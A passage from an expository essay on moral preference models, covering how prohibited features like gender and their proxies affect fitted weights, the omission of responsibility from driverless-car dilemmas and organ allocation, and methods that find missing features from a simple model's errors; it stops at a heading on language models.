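The arithmetic is simpler with ratings, but most moral preference models learn from choices and pass the scores through the sigmoid. Omitting a feature from such a model shrinks the other weights even when d is zero.

Suppose every pair of patients consists of a woman and a man, exactly one of whom has dependents, and it is equally likely to be either. If the woman has dependents, her lead is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and 73% of people choose her. If the man has them, his lead is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and 45% choose him. A model without gender can fit only the average, 59%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.37, so the weight on dependents falls from 0.4 to 0.37. If gender had a weight of 2 instead of 0.6, the weight on dependents would fall to 0.17.

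Removing gender from the model shrinks the weight on dependents because the sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0 and 100%. When people have a strong preference about gender, most of their choices are almost certain, and dependents can do little to change them. The other permitted weights shrink by roughly the same proportion, so the model ranks patients in almost the same order. But it will underestimate how far people agree when they compare two patients of the same gender. A weight can also fall this way when its feature is uncorrelated with the one removed, so the fall is not enough to show a correlation.

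### Hiding gender

People cannot react directly to a feature that is hidden from them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, compare hiding a feature to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose fair rules without knowing their own place in society. Gender is easy to leave out of a written patient profile but much harder to leave out of a picture of a pedestrian.

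Respondents may still guess a prohibited feature from the features they are shown. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* reproduces a kidney comparison in which one patient works 10 hours a week and has three elderly dependents, while the other works 30 hours and has none. The profiles leave out gender, but some respondents may picture the first patient as a woman who looks after her parents. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of post codes, which correlate with race and wealth, and expect this kind of indirect bias to be hard to detect and remove completely.

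The effect of guessing follows the same formula as before. Suppose respondents believe that women make up a larger share of patients with dependents than of those without, and call the difference b. They will then give dependents a weight of 0.4 + 0.6b. Assigning the features by coin toss does not remove this correlation, because it is in the respondents' beliefs rather than the profiles. Guessing also violates what *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning* calls the complete information assumption, that the modeller has all the information a respondent explicitly uses.

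Researchers could measure the guessing by hiding gender from a random half of the respondents. If dependents had a weight of 0.4 among those who saw gender and 0.52 among those who did not, b would be 0.2. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell how much of the weight on dependents reflects gender.

### Setting the weight to zero

Zeroing works better in the basic example. With gender in the model, linear regression gives weights of 0.4 for dependents and 0.6 for gender whatever the value of d, provided that the data include enough women without dependents and men with dependents. The analyst then sets the 0.6 to zero. If nearly every patient with dependents is a woman, too few cases separate the two features, and the estimates become unreliable.

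This approach has support outside the study of moral preferences. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) lists several possible legal remedies for proxy discrimination, including requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables". *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method for variables such as zip codes and credit scores, which are lawful to use in many settings but correlate with race or age. The method can eliminate the proxy effects and still predict as well as restricting those variables outright.

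Zeroing can go wrong when features interact. Suppose respondents think dependents matter more when the patient is a woman, and give them a weight of 0.8 for women and 0.4 for men. A model that codes women as 1 and men as 0 would represent this as:

0.4 × dependents + 0.6 × gender + 0.4 × (dependents × gender)

If the analyst deletes both terms that contain gender, dependents have a weight of 0.4 for everyone, which is the weight respondents gave them for men. If the model had coded men as 1 and women as 0, the same deletion would leave a weight of 0.8, so an arbitrary coding decision can double the importance of dependents. Averaging the two weights gives 0.6 under either coding, but the analyst has to know about the problem to do this.

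### Correcting for what people reject

Hiding, omitting and zeroing all require someone to decide beforehand that gender should not count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave much of that decision to respondents. They first ask the public which features should and should not influence who gets a kidney, and plan to ask doctors and hospital administrators as well. Researchers then clarify the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new respondents to check the result. This produces three lists, one each for the features people see as relevant, irrelevant and controversial.

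In the next step, respondents choose between patients whose relevant features conflict, with the option of flipping a coin. The researchers then model these choices to find which features influenced them. If a woman says that gender should not count but her choices give it a weight of 0.6, she has departed from her own standard, and the researchers can predict what she would choose without that influence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they want to help people apply their own standards rather than impose external ones. Their aim is close to Goodin's idea of respecting people's preferences about their preferences.

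In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority of participants wanted kidney allocation to ignore a patient's wealth, use of government assistance, race, religion, politics, gender and sexual orientation. Almost all thought that age should count, so filtering by these answers would keep age, which Rule 9 prohibits for German cars. Participants disagreed about whether dependents should count, which is the permitted feature in the example above.

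The method depends on honest answers. Someone may say that race is irrelevant because that is the respectable answer, and the correction would then attribute to them a standard they do not hold. If someone openly wants race to count, the researchers must either keep that preference or overrule it with the majority's list, which would impose an external standard. Rejecting a feature also leaves its proxies in place. Most participants rejected wealth but accepted smoking, which is more common among poorer people in many countries.

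Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg plan to detect such leaks by comparing the probability that a Black patient gets a kidney with the probability for a white patient, other features being equal. Taken literally, this comparison would find nothing, because a model without information about race gives the same score to any two patients who match on everything else, including their post codes. To find a leak, they would have to match patients only on the features they consider legitimate, such as urgency, and let the suspected proxies vary. Deciding which features are legitimate is another moral judgement. They call their suggestions rough and say they have not tested all of them.

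The table gives the weight on dependents that each method produces in the original example, without interactions or the sigmoid.

| Method | Gender and dependents independent (d = 0) | Gender and dependents correlated (d = 0.5) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0.4 + 0.6b | 0.4 + 0.6b | Respondents may guess the feature |
| Omit | 0.4 | 0.7 | Other features absorb its influence |
| Zero | 0.4 | 0.4 | Interactions can leave one group's weights for everyone |
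| Correct | 0.4 if the respondent rejects gender | 0.4 if the respondent rejects gender | It relies on what people say they reject |

### Finding proxies without removing too much

Real data may contain dozens of possible proxies, and researchers disagree about what a proxy is. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) found some definitions based on statistical dependence and others based on causal effects or intentions. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson look for parts of a model that correlate closely with the protected attribute and influence the output.

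Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, tests only how much a feature reveals about group membership. For each value or range of the feature, the test finds the share of people who belong to the group. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold, which depends on the group's size. For example, if an analyst flags any feature that multiplies the odds of membership by at least 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the population and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would make proxies for small minorities much harder to find.

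The dependents feature would pass this test easily. Knowing that a patient has dependents raises the chance that the patient is a woman from 50% to 75%, which only triples the odds. Yet omitting gender from the model shifted half of gender's weight to dependents. A feature can be a weak clue to an individual's gender and still carry much of a prejudice, so analysts should also check how the feature's weight changes when they add the prohibited feature to the model.

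Deleting a suspected proxy can make discrimination worse. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes an artificial dataset in which two features together act as a proxy for group membership. When the researchers dropped one feature and refitted the model, their measure of discrimination rose from 14.0% to 24.8%. They reduced it to zero by keeping both features and altering the data for one of the groups, which required knowing who belonged to that group.

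An analyst might try to remove every trace of gender from the permitted features. In the kidney example, the analyst could take each patient's value for dependents and subtract the average for that patient's gender. The average is 0.75 for women and 0.25 for men, so a woman with dependents would get 0.25 and a man with dependents 0.75. The adjusted feature has the same average for both genders, but a man now gets three times as much credit as a woman for the same family responsibilities.

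Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found a similar problem in prediction. If a model's internal representations have the same distribution in every group, so that they don't reveal group membership, the model must make positive predictions equally often for each group, even when the true rates differ. If a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, the model's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points. In a test on Adult, a dataset of American incomes, removing group information cut the gap in positive predictions from 40 points to 4, but a standard measure of the gap in error rates rose from 28 points to 40.

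Germany's former triage law prohibited doctors from considering age but allowed them to consider a patient's short-term chance of survival, which is often lower for older patients. A model may use this chance as evidence of who will live, but should not use it as a proxy for a preference against older patients. Setting the weight on age to zero respects this distinction, while removing everything correlated with age would damage the one criterion the law permitted.

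### When should researchers record the feature?

Recent work on algorithmic fairness mostly favours recording protected attributes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that leaving them out reduces explicit bias but not bias that comes through correlated features. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers first train a model on all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones, because excluding them can hide unfairness between subgroups. This is good advice for diagnosing a model, but it does not show that the final model should use gender to rank patients.

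Developers can use a prohibited feature to detect and reduce bias without using it to make decisions. Sharma proposes adjusting proxies for the feature. For example, a lender might cap the recorded length of an applicant's credit history so that it reveals less about age. The method uses group membership to find proxies and train the adjustment, but not to decide on a new applicant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg likewise note that a system needs data on forbidden attributes to detect bias, but should use that data differently from other data.

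Researchers who don't record an attribute may have to estimate it later. Lenders often infer race from surnames and addresses, which are themselves potential proxies. Sharma points out that these estimates make the differences between groups look smaller than they are, so an analyst can miss a real proxy without lowering the detection threshold.

Some studies have good reasons not to record a feature. Asking about it may legitimise the idea that it matters, and the European Union's data protection law requires organisations to collect only the data they need. If a survey assigns features independently, gives respondents few clues to the hidden one, and will not guide real decisions, hiding the feature is simpler and probably good enough.

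Recording a prohibited feature is better than omitting it when a model learns from real decisions, when respondents are likely to guess the feature anyway, or when a hospital or manufacturer will act on the results. For a kidney model, researchers would show gender in the survey, fit the model with gender and its interactions included, and average out gender's effect before anyone uses the weights. The hospital's ranking system would then not need patients' gender, but the hospital's auditors would still need it to check who receives the kidneys.

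## What is lost when responsibility and other considerations are left out?

A model can leave out features that should count, as well as ones that should not, such as gender in a kidney model. The Moral Machine, for example, gives no reason for the car's brake failure. If the passengers had ignored a warning light for weeks, many people would think that they should bear the danger, rather than a stranger on the crossing. Visitors did not know the cause, so they could not take it into account, and neither can a model trained on their answers.

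### What the dilemmas omit

The cause of the accident is one of several omissions:

| Omitted consideration | What a dilemma could have included |
|---|---|
| Who caused the danger | The car's owner had skipped a brake service |
| Who accepted the risk | The passengers had volunteered to test a prototype |
| Special obligations | One of the pedestrians is a passenger's daughter |
| Intentions | A pedestrian stepped out to pull a toddler back |
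| Uncertain outcomes | The passengers have airbags and will probably survive |
| A lottery | The car could pick a side at random |

Awad and colleagues acknowledge two of these omissions, uncertainty and family ties. They call perfect certainty technologically unrealistic and note that their earlier research on family ties had covered only Americans. They do not mention who caused the accident in their list of limitations, although members of the team later wrote in Behavioral Scientist that they had not included every factor relevant to such decisions.

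Their defence, that simple dilemmas isolate general principles, is a good reason not to simulate every detail of a crash, but a weaker reason to leave out responsibility. An experiment can vary the cause of an accident just as the Moral Machine varies a traffic light. In half of the dilemmas, the accident could happen because the owner had skipped a brake service, and in the other half because a sound part had broken without warning. The main drawback would be that a technical fault is hard to visualise, as Awad mentions in his thesis.

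### Who created the danger?

A principle that people follow when responsibility is absent may also fail when it is present. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* compares two accidents that put the same number of people at risk. In the first, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall without looking and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking back to work. In the second, three marathon runners jump a barrier into traffic because misleading signs have led them off the closed route. The driver can again hit either the three or a single passer-by.

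Kauppinen, a philosopher, thinks the driver should spare the passer-by in the first case and the runners in the second. A model that counts only lives would favour the group of three in both cases. Kauppinen considers the students "liable" to harm, meaning they have lost their right not to suffer it, but denies that they deserve it. It would be unfair to make someone else bear the harm from a risk the students took, whereas the runners had no way of knowing they were taking a risk.

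On this account, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they meet three conditions. They were in a position to know that their action created a real risk, they could have done something else without unreasonable cost, and they acted voluntarily. These conditions show why crossing on red, the Moral Machine's nearest equivalent, is a poor substitute for responsibility:

| Person | Breaks a traffic rule? | Responsible for the danger? |
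|---|---|---|
| Adult who crosses on red while reading a phone | Yes | Yes |
| Child of five who runs out on red | Yes | No, too young to know the risk |
| Adult on a road with no safe crossing for miles | Possibly | Probably not, since the alternative is too costly |
| Person whom someone pushes into the road | Technically | No, did not act voluntarily |
| Passenger who knowingly neglected the brakes | Not by crossing | Yes |

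The last row matters most for the Moral Machine, because the site records legality only for pedestrians. It has no feature that could record that a passenger is at fault, even if the passenger had maintained the car badly.

### What responsibility does to a prediction

Suppose a model gives each life a weight of 1, and a car can save either its two passengers or one pedestrian. The passengers score 2 and the pedestrian scores 1. From this difference of 1, the model predicts a 0.73 probability that people will save the passengers.

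Now suppose that both passengers share responsibility for the brake failure, which subtracts 0.8 from their score for each of them. Their score falls to 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. The lead becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the probability falls to 0.35. If only one passenger had neglected the brakes and the other had only accepted a lift, the score would be 1.2 and the probability 0.55.

A model without the feature makes the same prediction in all three cases. If respondents knew the cause, and both passengers were at fault in half of the dilemmas and neither was in the rest, the best single prediction would be about 0.54. That is 19 percentage points too low when the passengers are innocent and 19 points too high when they are at fault.

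When a scenario leaves out the cause, respondents may supply one themselves. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, on how people judge the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, none of whom controlled the vehicle. Participants held the owner and the driverless taxi passenger more responsible for an accident than the ordinary taxi passenger because they expected people who use driverless cars to foresee what might happen, not because they thought those people had more control. Some of the Moral Machine's visitors may have reasoned the same way, which could partly explain the visitors' slight preference for pedestrians over passengers.

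Uncertainty can also reverse a prediction. In the earlier example, the two blameless passengers might each have a 10% chance of dying if the car hits a barrier, while the pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying if hit. If people weigh expected deaths, the passengers score 0.2 and the pedestrian 0.9. The passengers' lead is then −0.7, and the probability that people will save them drops from 0.73 to 0.33.

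Over millions of journeys, small risks of this kind add up to a choice about how deaths are distributed. Awad and colleagues imagine two programs that each kill 20 people where ordinary cars would have killed 100. One kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and the other kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. They say that data from simple dilemmas cannot settle which program is better, but can be a starting point for experiments on the question.

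### Sharing a risk by lottery

Kauppinen applies the three conditions to careful users as well. In one example, freak circumstances send a well-maintained driverless car off the road, and it can either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or plunge into a ravine with its user. The user did nothing wrong, but chose to travel in a heavy machine that could foreseeably endanger others, so Kauppinen assigns the user a low degree of liability and the sunbather none.

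The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had argued that such a user was just unlucky, because they had done nothing different from any other user. Kauppinen agrees that the user is blameless, but argues that the question is who should bear the harm, not who is to blame. Since the two people cannot share a death, the car could divide the risk between them, for instance with a 4/5 chance of endangering the user and a 1/5 chance of endangering the sunbather.

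A forced choice cannot show whether people support the lottery. Even if everyone supports it, they may all pick the sunbather when they must choose one person to save, and a model will then predict agreement near 100%. A prediction of 80% would not describe the lottery either, because the figure is the share of people who would save the sunbather, not how often they want the car to do so.

Special obligations are easier to leave out of a car's rules. A driver may have a special reason to protect their own child, and Kauppinen allows for such exceptions. But a programmer writes one rule for thousands of families and has no special tie to any of them. Leaving family ties out of a survey is still a loss if the aim is to describe how people judge drivers.

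### Experiments that include responsibility

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) looked for attributes in biomedical ethics, where some writers argue that patients can forfeit a claim to care by causing their own illness. They recruited 100 people on campus, 73 of them aged 18 to 24, and described traffic situations to them, some life-threatening and some ordinary. Participants rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the ten attributes.

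| Attribute | Life-threatening situations | Ordinary situations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability, such as disability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 |

People rated responsibility well above social status, which the Moral Machine did include. The lottery had a low average rating, but in life-threatening situations opinions varied more about it than about anything else, so a minority may have wanted it strongly. Relevance ratings do not show how much of one thing people would give up for another. Measuring that requires having people make choices.

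Gros, Kester and colleagues collected such choices later in 2025 in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. An Ethical Goal Function is a utility formula that a car could use to compare its possible actions. The researchers recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, 78% of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each participant read 24 dilemmas and, for each one, chose one of two actions or chose to do nothing.

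The options varied in physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm. According to the paper, participants in previous experiments had consistently ranked the first five as most relevant. Yet perceived vulnerability, which the new experiment left out, scored higher than responsibility in both kinds of situation in the ratings above.

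Responsibility had four levels: the person at risk had run into the road without looking, had been distracted, was on a crosswalk, or had fallen victim to something external such as a push. In dilemmas about severe injury or death, harming someone on a crosswalk had a weight of −1.89 compared with harming someone who had run out without looking. With that gap, if the two actions differed in nothing else, 87% of people would choose to spare the person on the crosswalk. In dilemmas with at most minor injuries, the gap was 0.49, and 62% would.

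These weights are less exact than they look. The estimates for many levels were strongly correlated, so their effects were hard to separate. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several levels, including "fully responsible", before testing the model on choices not used to fit it. The model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. That figure covers all the attributes together, so it does not measure how much responsibility contributed. Participants also often disagreed, so no single set of weights could have matched them all.

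Only 15% of participants thought a car should always consider responsibility, while all of them thought it should always consider physical harm. Several doubted that a more responsible person should suffer a worse injury, and many gave responsibility less importance when the person was a child. A model with a single weight for responsibility cannot represent this last view. It would also need an interaction between responsibility and age.

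### Character and intentions

Research on the agent-deed-consequence model also covers intentions. *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) proposed that people judge a situation by simultaneously evaluating a person's character, what that person does, and what results. In later work on traffic, the agent component includes the driver's intentions.

*Morality on the road* (2025) applies the model to everyday driving, with 274 people who had at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school. The parent stops at a yellow light or accelerates through it, and the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Participants rated how acceptable the parent's conduct was, from 1 to 10. All three components affected the ratings. The averages for the first two were:

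| Parent | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Caring | 4.59 | 7.77 |

Obeying the rule added 1.8 points to an abusive parent's rating and 3.2 to a caring one's, so the components did not simply add up. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* found a sharper interaction in judgements about people at work, where character and consequences appeared to make no difference when the deed was bad. In the first traffic story, however, philosophers still rated a caring rule-breaker higher than an abusive one. In a second traffic story, about taking a cat to the vet, the components explained very little of the variation in ratings, so the results rest largely on one scenario.

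*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to lay people and to video. Its first study included 457 professional ethicists, about half of whom read a story while the others watched a clip. Across both studies, the driver's character had a strong, consistent effect on judgements. The effects of following rules and avoiding a collision were less robust and varied with the format. In the earlier study of philosophers, by contrast, the deed had the largest effect.

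Both traffic papers examined how acceptable a driver's conduct was, not whom a car should endanger. A person's cruelty at home is no reason to hit that person in an accident. There is more reason to count intentions when they concern the danger itself, as when someone runs into the road to rescue a child. A feature for "good character" would include both the cruelty and the rescuer's intentions, so it would again rank people by worth, which is what made social status objectionable.

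### The case against counting responsibility

The first difficulty is that responsibility is hard to observe. To tell the students from the marathon runners, a driver has to guess what they knew and why they ran. Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at this and that driverless cars of the time were not, since they occasionally misread traffic lights. Driverless cars now operate in some American cities, but recognising that someone is running does not show whether they are reckless or fleeing an attacker.

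Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes if recklessness were uncommon. Suppose that 10 of every 100 pedestrians in danger are reckless, and that a car recognises 8 of them but wrongly classifies 9 of the other 90 as reckless. It then treats 17 people as responsible, 9 of whom are innocent. Kauppinen suggests handing control to human drivers in places where such judgements matter most, but accepts that this would probably cause more accidents overall.

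Fault is also easier to see in some people than in others. A car could record missed brake services, but not that its owner could not afford the repair and had no other way to get to work. That owner may fail the second condition for responsibility, because the alternative was too costly. Poorer neighbourhoods may also have fewer safe crossings. A model that counted missed services and illegal crossings would then penalise poverty, even if wealth was not among its features.

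The penalty can also be harsh. Kauppinen's argument draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck but may have to bear the consequences of their own choices. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked this view in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). In one of her examples, an uninsured driver causes an accident by making an illegal turn. The paramedics learn who was at fault and leave the driver to die by the road. Anderson thought no theory of equality should permit this. She also objected to the state examining citizens' lives to decide who deserves help.

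Kauppinen can reply that nobody else needs those paramedics, so they could save the driver without harming anyone else, whereas the truck must hit somebody. Responsibility may be a fair way to choose between two people even if it is never a reason to abandon someone when no such choice is needed. This reply answers Anderson's example, but it does not show how large the penalty should be.

In the brake example, a weight of 1 per life and a penalty of 0.8 leave each passenger who neglected the brakes with 0.2. Five such passengers would count as much as one pedestrian, a ratio that few people would defend if they saw it written down. The Ethical Goal Function weights also produce a harsh result. Killing someone who ran out without looking scores −0.70, while severely injuring someone on a crosswalk scores 0.45 − 1.89 = −1.44, so if nothing else differed, the formula would favor killing the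 careless person. Because the weights are uncertain, that result may not reflect the participants' considered view, and their comments suggest that many would have rejected it.

Designers could limit the harshness by using responsibility only to break ties, when both options put the same number of people at risk of the same harm. Carelessness would then count against people only when sparing them would expose as many others to that harm.

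### Drinking and organ transplants

Drinking is a useful test because many people hold patients responsible for it, and because hospitals have more time than cars to examine the facts. Freedman and colleagues included drinking habits in a study of kidney exchange. Drinking can matter for two reasons, which a model should treat separately. Heavy drinking after a transplant may damage the new organ, which affects how much good the transplant will do, and drinking before it may have caused the illness, which bears on the patient's responsibility.

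If patient profiles mention drinking but not the expected benefit of a transplant, the weight on drinking will combine the effects of both. A respondent who blames nobody may still choose the patient who does not drink because they think the organ will last longer. Researchers can separate these reasons by stating each patient's expected benefit and varying it independently of drinking. Any weight that remains on drinking is then more likely to reflect blame or dislike.

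The argument from responsibility fits livers better than kidneys. Heavy drinking can destroy a liver, but it is rarely the main cause of kidney failure, so a kidney patient who loses priority for drinking is mostly being penalized for a way of life. In 1991, the physicians Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that patients with alcohol-related liver failure should have lower priority for liver transplants. They held these patients responsible for failing to seek treatment for alcoholism before their livers failed, not for being alcoholics. In the same journal that year, Carl Cohen and Martin Benjamin objected that hospitals do not rank other patients by their conduct.

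Moss and Siegler's version avoids blaming people for an addiction, but it still has trouble meeting Kauppinen's three conditions. Some patients cannot find or afford treatment, and addiction weakens the control that makes a choice voluntary. Decades may separate the first drink from the illness, with genes, poverty and other diseases contributing, whereas the students landed in front of the truck seconds after they jumped. Cohen and Benjamin also make a strong point about consistency. A hospital that penalises drinkers but not people who smoked, skied recklessly or ignored medical advice is singling out an unpopular group.

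If a hospital penalised drinking, patients would have a reason to hide it from their doctors, who need to know about it to treat them. These are good reasons to leave blame for drinking out of an allocation rule while keeping the expected benefit in. They are not reasons against asking about drinking in a survey, which may be the only way to find out how much of the public's preference comes from blame.

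### Can any list be complete?

Participants in both Dutch studies had doubts about the lists of attributes they were given. In the first, they split almost evenly over whether the attributes completely defined a car's decisions, and their suggestions led Gros and colleagues to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. In the second, which already included environmental harm, 19% answered yes to the same question, 48% maybe and 33% no. The second survey, unlike the first, offered "maybe" as an answer, so these figures do not show that the list had become worse.

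The existing features already covered some of the suggested additions. Participants wanted the weather included, for example, and Gros and colleagues reply that a car would take it into account when estimating physical harm. A broad feature can cover many details. "Moral responsibility" likewise covers pushes, distractions, missing crossings and neglected brakes, as well as cases nobody thought of when writing the list.

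But the broader a feature is, the more judgement it takes to apply. The experiment told participants that a person was "fully responsible", but on a road or in a hospital someone has to decide whether that is true. Narrow features such as "crossed on red" are easy to observe but leave out much of what matters. A short list of broad features can be nearly complete only if the hard moral decisions move from weighting the features to deciding how they apply to each case.

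A list of features needs only to be complete enough for its purpose. Researchers can test it by adding one fact to a dilemma without changing any listed feature. For example, if many people change their answer when they learn that the runners had followed a misleading sign, the list lacks something they care about. This test can detect only omissions that researchers think to check.

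## Can an algorithm find the features instead?

Researchers could get past this limit if a computer could search for missing features. They have tried this in two ways, by looking for patterns in a simple model's mistakes and by asking a language model which facts of a case matter morally.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed the first method on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It has four steps:

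1. Fit a simple model. Theirs had 22 features: a count for each of the 20 character types, whether the car must swerve, and whether the group is crossing illegally.
2. Train a neural network on the same decisions. A neural network is a flexible model with thousands of adjustable numbers, and it can learn combinations of facts that nobody specified.
3. List the dilemmas for which the two models' predictions differ most.
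4. Work out what these dilemmas have in common, add it to the simple model as a new feature, and start again.

The third step compares the simple model with the network rather than with people's answers, because the answers contain noise. In one dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 answers, 99.4% favoured killing the people, compared with only 11% to 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance could not produce such a gap, so a technical fault or one visitor's repeated clicks seems more likely. The simple model predicted 12% and the network 17%, so neither had learned this odd result. A researcher who started with the largest gap between the simple model and people's answers would have been trying to explain a probable error in the data.

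In general, the average squared gap between the simple model's predictions and people's answers is the model's true error plus the noise in the answers. When researchers use the network's predictions in place of people's answers, the network's mistakes replace the noise. This helps only if the network is accurate, which takes a lot of data. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the network outperformed the simple models only after training on about 100,000 decisions.

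### What the errors revealed

The earlier paper also has the clearest example of a feature found this way. A car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing on red, and it can swerve into a cat that is crossing on green. Visitors saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted 41.1%. The simple model had learned separate penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat.

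The simple model made the same mistake about a doctor, an old woman and a baby in a stroller, so the researchers added a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals. In utility scores, a 41.1% chance puts the woman 0.36 behind the cat, and a 77.9% chance puts her 1.26 ahead. If the other weights stayed the same, the new feature would have to add about 1.6 to her side.

A second group of errors pointed to a feature for dilemmas that set the old against the young. The researchers noticed that both features matched types of dilemma that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the site, and they added the other four of the six types. The method's first discovery therefore largely repeated the designers' own list. Accuracy on new dilemmas rose from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the network's 77.4%.

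Later rounds found patterns that nobody had built in. When a car was heading for a boy crossing on red, with an old man on the other side, visitors saved the boy 64% of the time. With a man added to each side, they saved the boy's side only 52% of the time. A standard model predicts no change, because the two men cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that visitors excuse children who cross alone because the children may not know they are doing wrong, but expect an adult to know better. This is close to the first of Kauppinen's conditions for responsibility, and a designer could easily have missed it.

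The researchers also discovered that the model, even with the humans-against-animals feature, overestimated how often visitors would save criminals rather than pets. They had to add a separate feature for criminals against animals, with a weight of −0.73, which cancels most of the 1.03 that humans otherwise gain. They call the effect "criminal dehumanization" and confirmed it in a new experiment, in which people saved a criminal over a dog 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved other men.

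### Who reads the errors?

After the network shows where the simple model fails, a person decides what the failures have in common. Agrawal and colleagues think this step should involve a person. They cite a case in which models trained on medical images had picked up information about the hospital instead of the disease, and a human reader would reject such a feature.

The same person also names the feature, and the name can imply a moral judgement. Agrawal and colleagues classify "male versus female" and "fat versus fit" as deontological principles, meaning moral rules that do not depend on consequences. The model would make the same predictions if they had called these features biases.

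Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the reading in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. They replaced the purpose-built network with Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments. They then gave the simple model's errors to a language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrote the simple model's code. They tested this on choices between two imaginary products, each with ratings from four experts. After five rounds, the best of the rewritten models fitted people's choices slightly better than Centaur did.

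One of the best models combined the four ratings in a new way, giving extra weight to the most reliable expert, but the researchers had supplied the ratings themselves. A similar system for moral dilemmas could find that two known facts interact, but not that people care about the cause of a brake failure if none of the dilemmas include that cause.

### Why accuracy cannot settle what is relevant

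Agrawal and colleagues compared their method with one that doesn't require anyone to read errors. They began with 1,562 features, which were the original ones and combinations of two or three of them. They fitted the model, deleted every feature whose weight could plausibly be zero, and repeated these steps until 181 features remained. Accuracy stayed between 75.7% and 75.9% throughout.

| Model | Number of features | Accuracy |
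|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 22 | 75.6% |
| With combinations of two and three | 1,562 | 75.7% |
| The same model after deletions | 181 | 75.8% |
| Simple model after four rounds of reading errors | About 210 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 42 inputs | 76.8% |

The first three models are almost equally accurate despite using very different feature lists, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one list to another, but the lists can still differ morally. The deletions removed the stand-alone features for "criminal" and "cat", presumably because their weights were close to zero. Apart from a few combinations, a criminal then adds nothing to a group's score, while a dog adds 0.15 and a man 0.69. With a different coding, the same deletion could have made a criminal's life count as much as any other man's.

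Even models this close in accuracy can be ranked with some confidence, because a tenth of a percentage point of 15 million decisions is about 15,000 choices. But the ranking shows only which model best describes what visitors chose. Suppose that in pairs that differ only in gender, visitors save the woman 56% of the time, as in the Moral Machine's average. A model that uses gender can be right 56% of the time by always predicting that they will save her, while a model without it can only guess and will be right 50% of the time. Selecting features by accuracy will therefore keep gender on the list because visitors were biased.

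One model in the earlier paper gave all humans the same weight and all animals another, which is close to what the German rules require. It predicted 63.0% of choices correctly, compared with 73.2% for a model with a separate weight for each character. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy would reject the more egalitarian model.

Low accuracy can still rule out a list as a description of people. A model that gave every character the same weight, pets included, was right only 57.1% of the time, so visitors clearly did not choose that way. But even the highest possible accuracy would not show that a list is complete. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that always predicting the majority's choice on each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, with the remaining errors due to disagreement among visitors. A model could reach that limit without any feature for consent or negligence, because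 the dilemmas never varied them.

The method does expose prejudice in more detail than a short list of features would. For example, it showed that when there was no traffic signal and the car was heading for a man or a large person, people treated that person almost like someone crossing on red. They were less likely to treat women and athletes this way. This detail helps anyone studying bias, but a car that used the resulting model would reproduce the bias in the same detail.

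### Asking a language model

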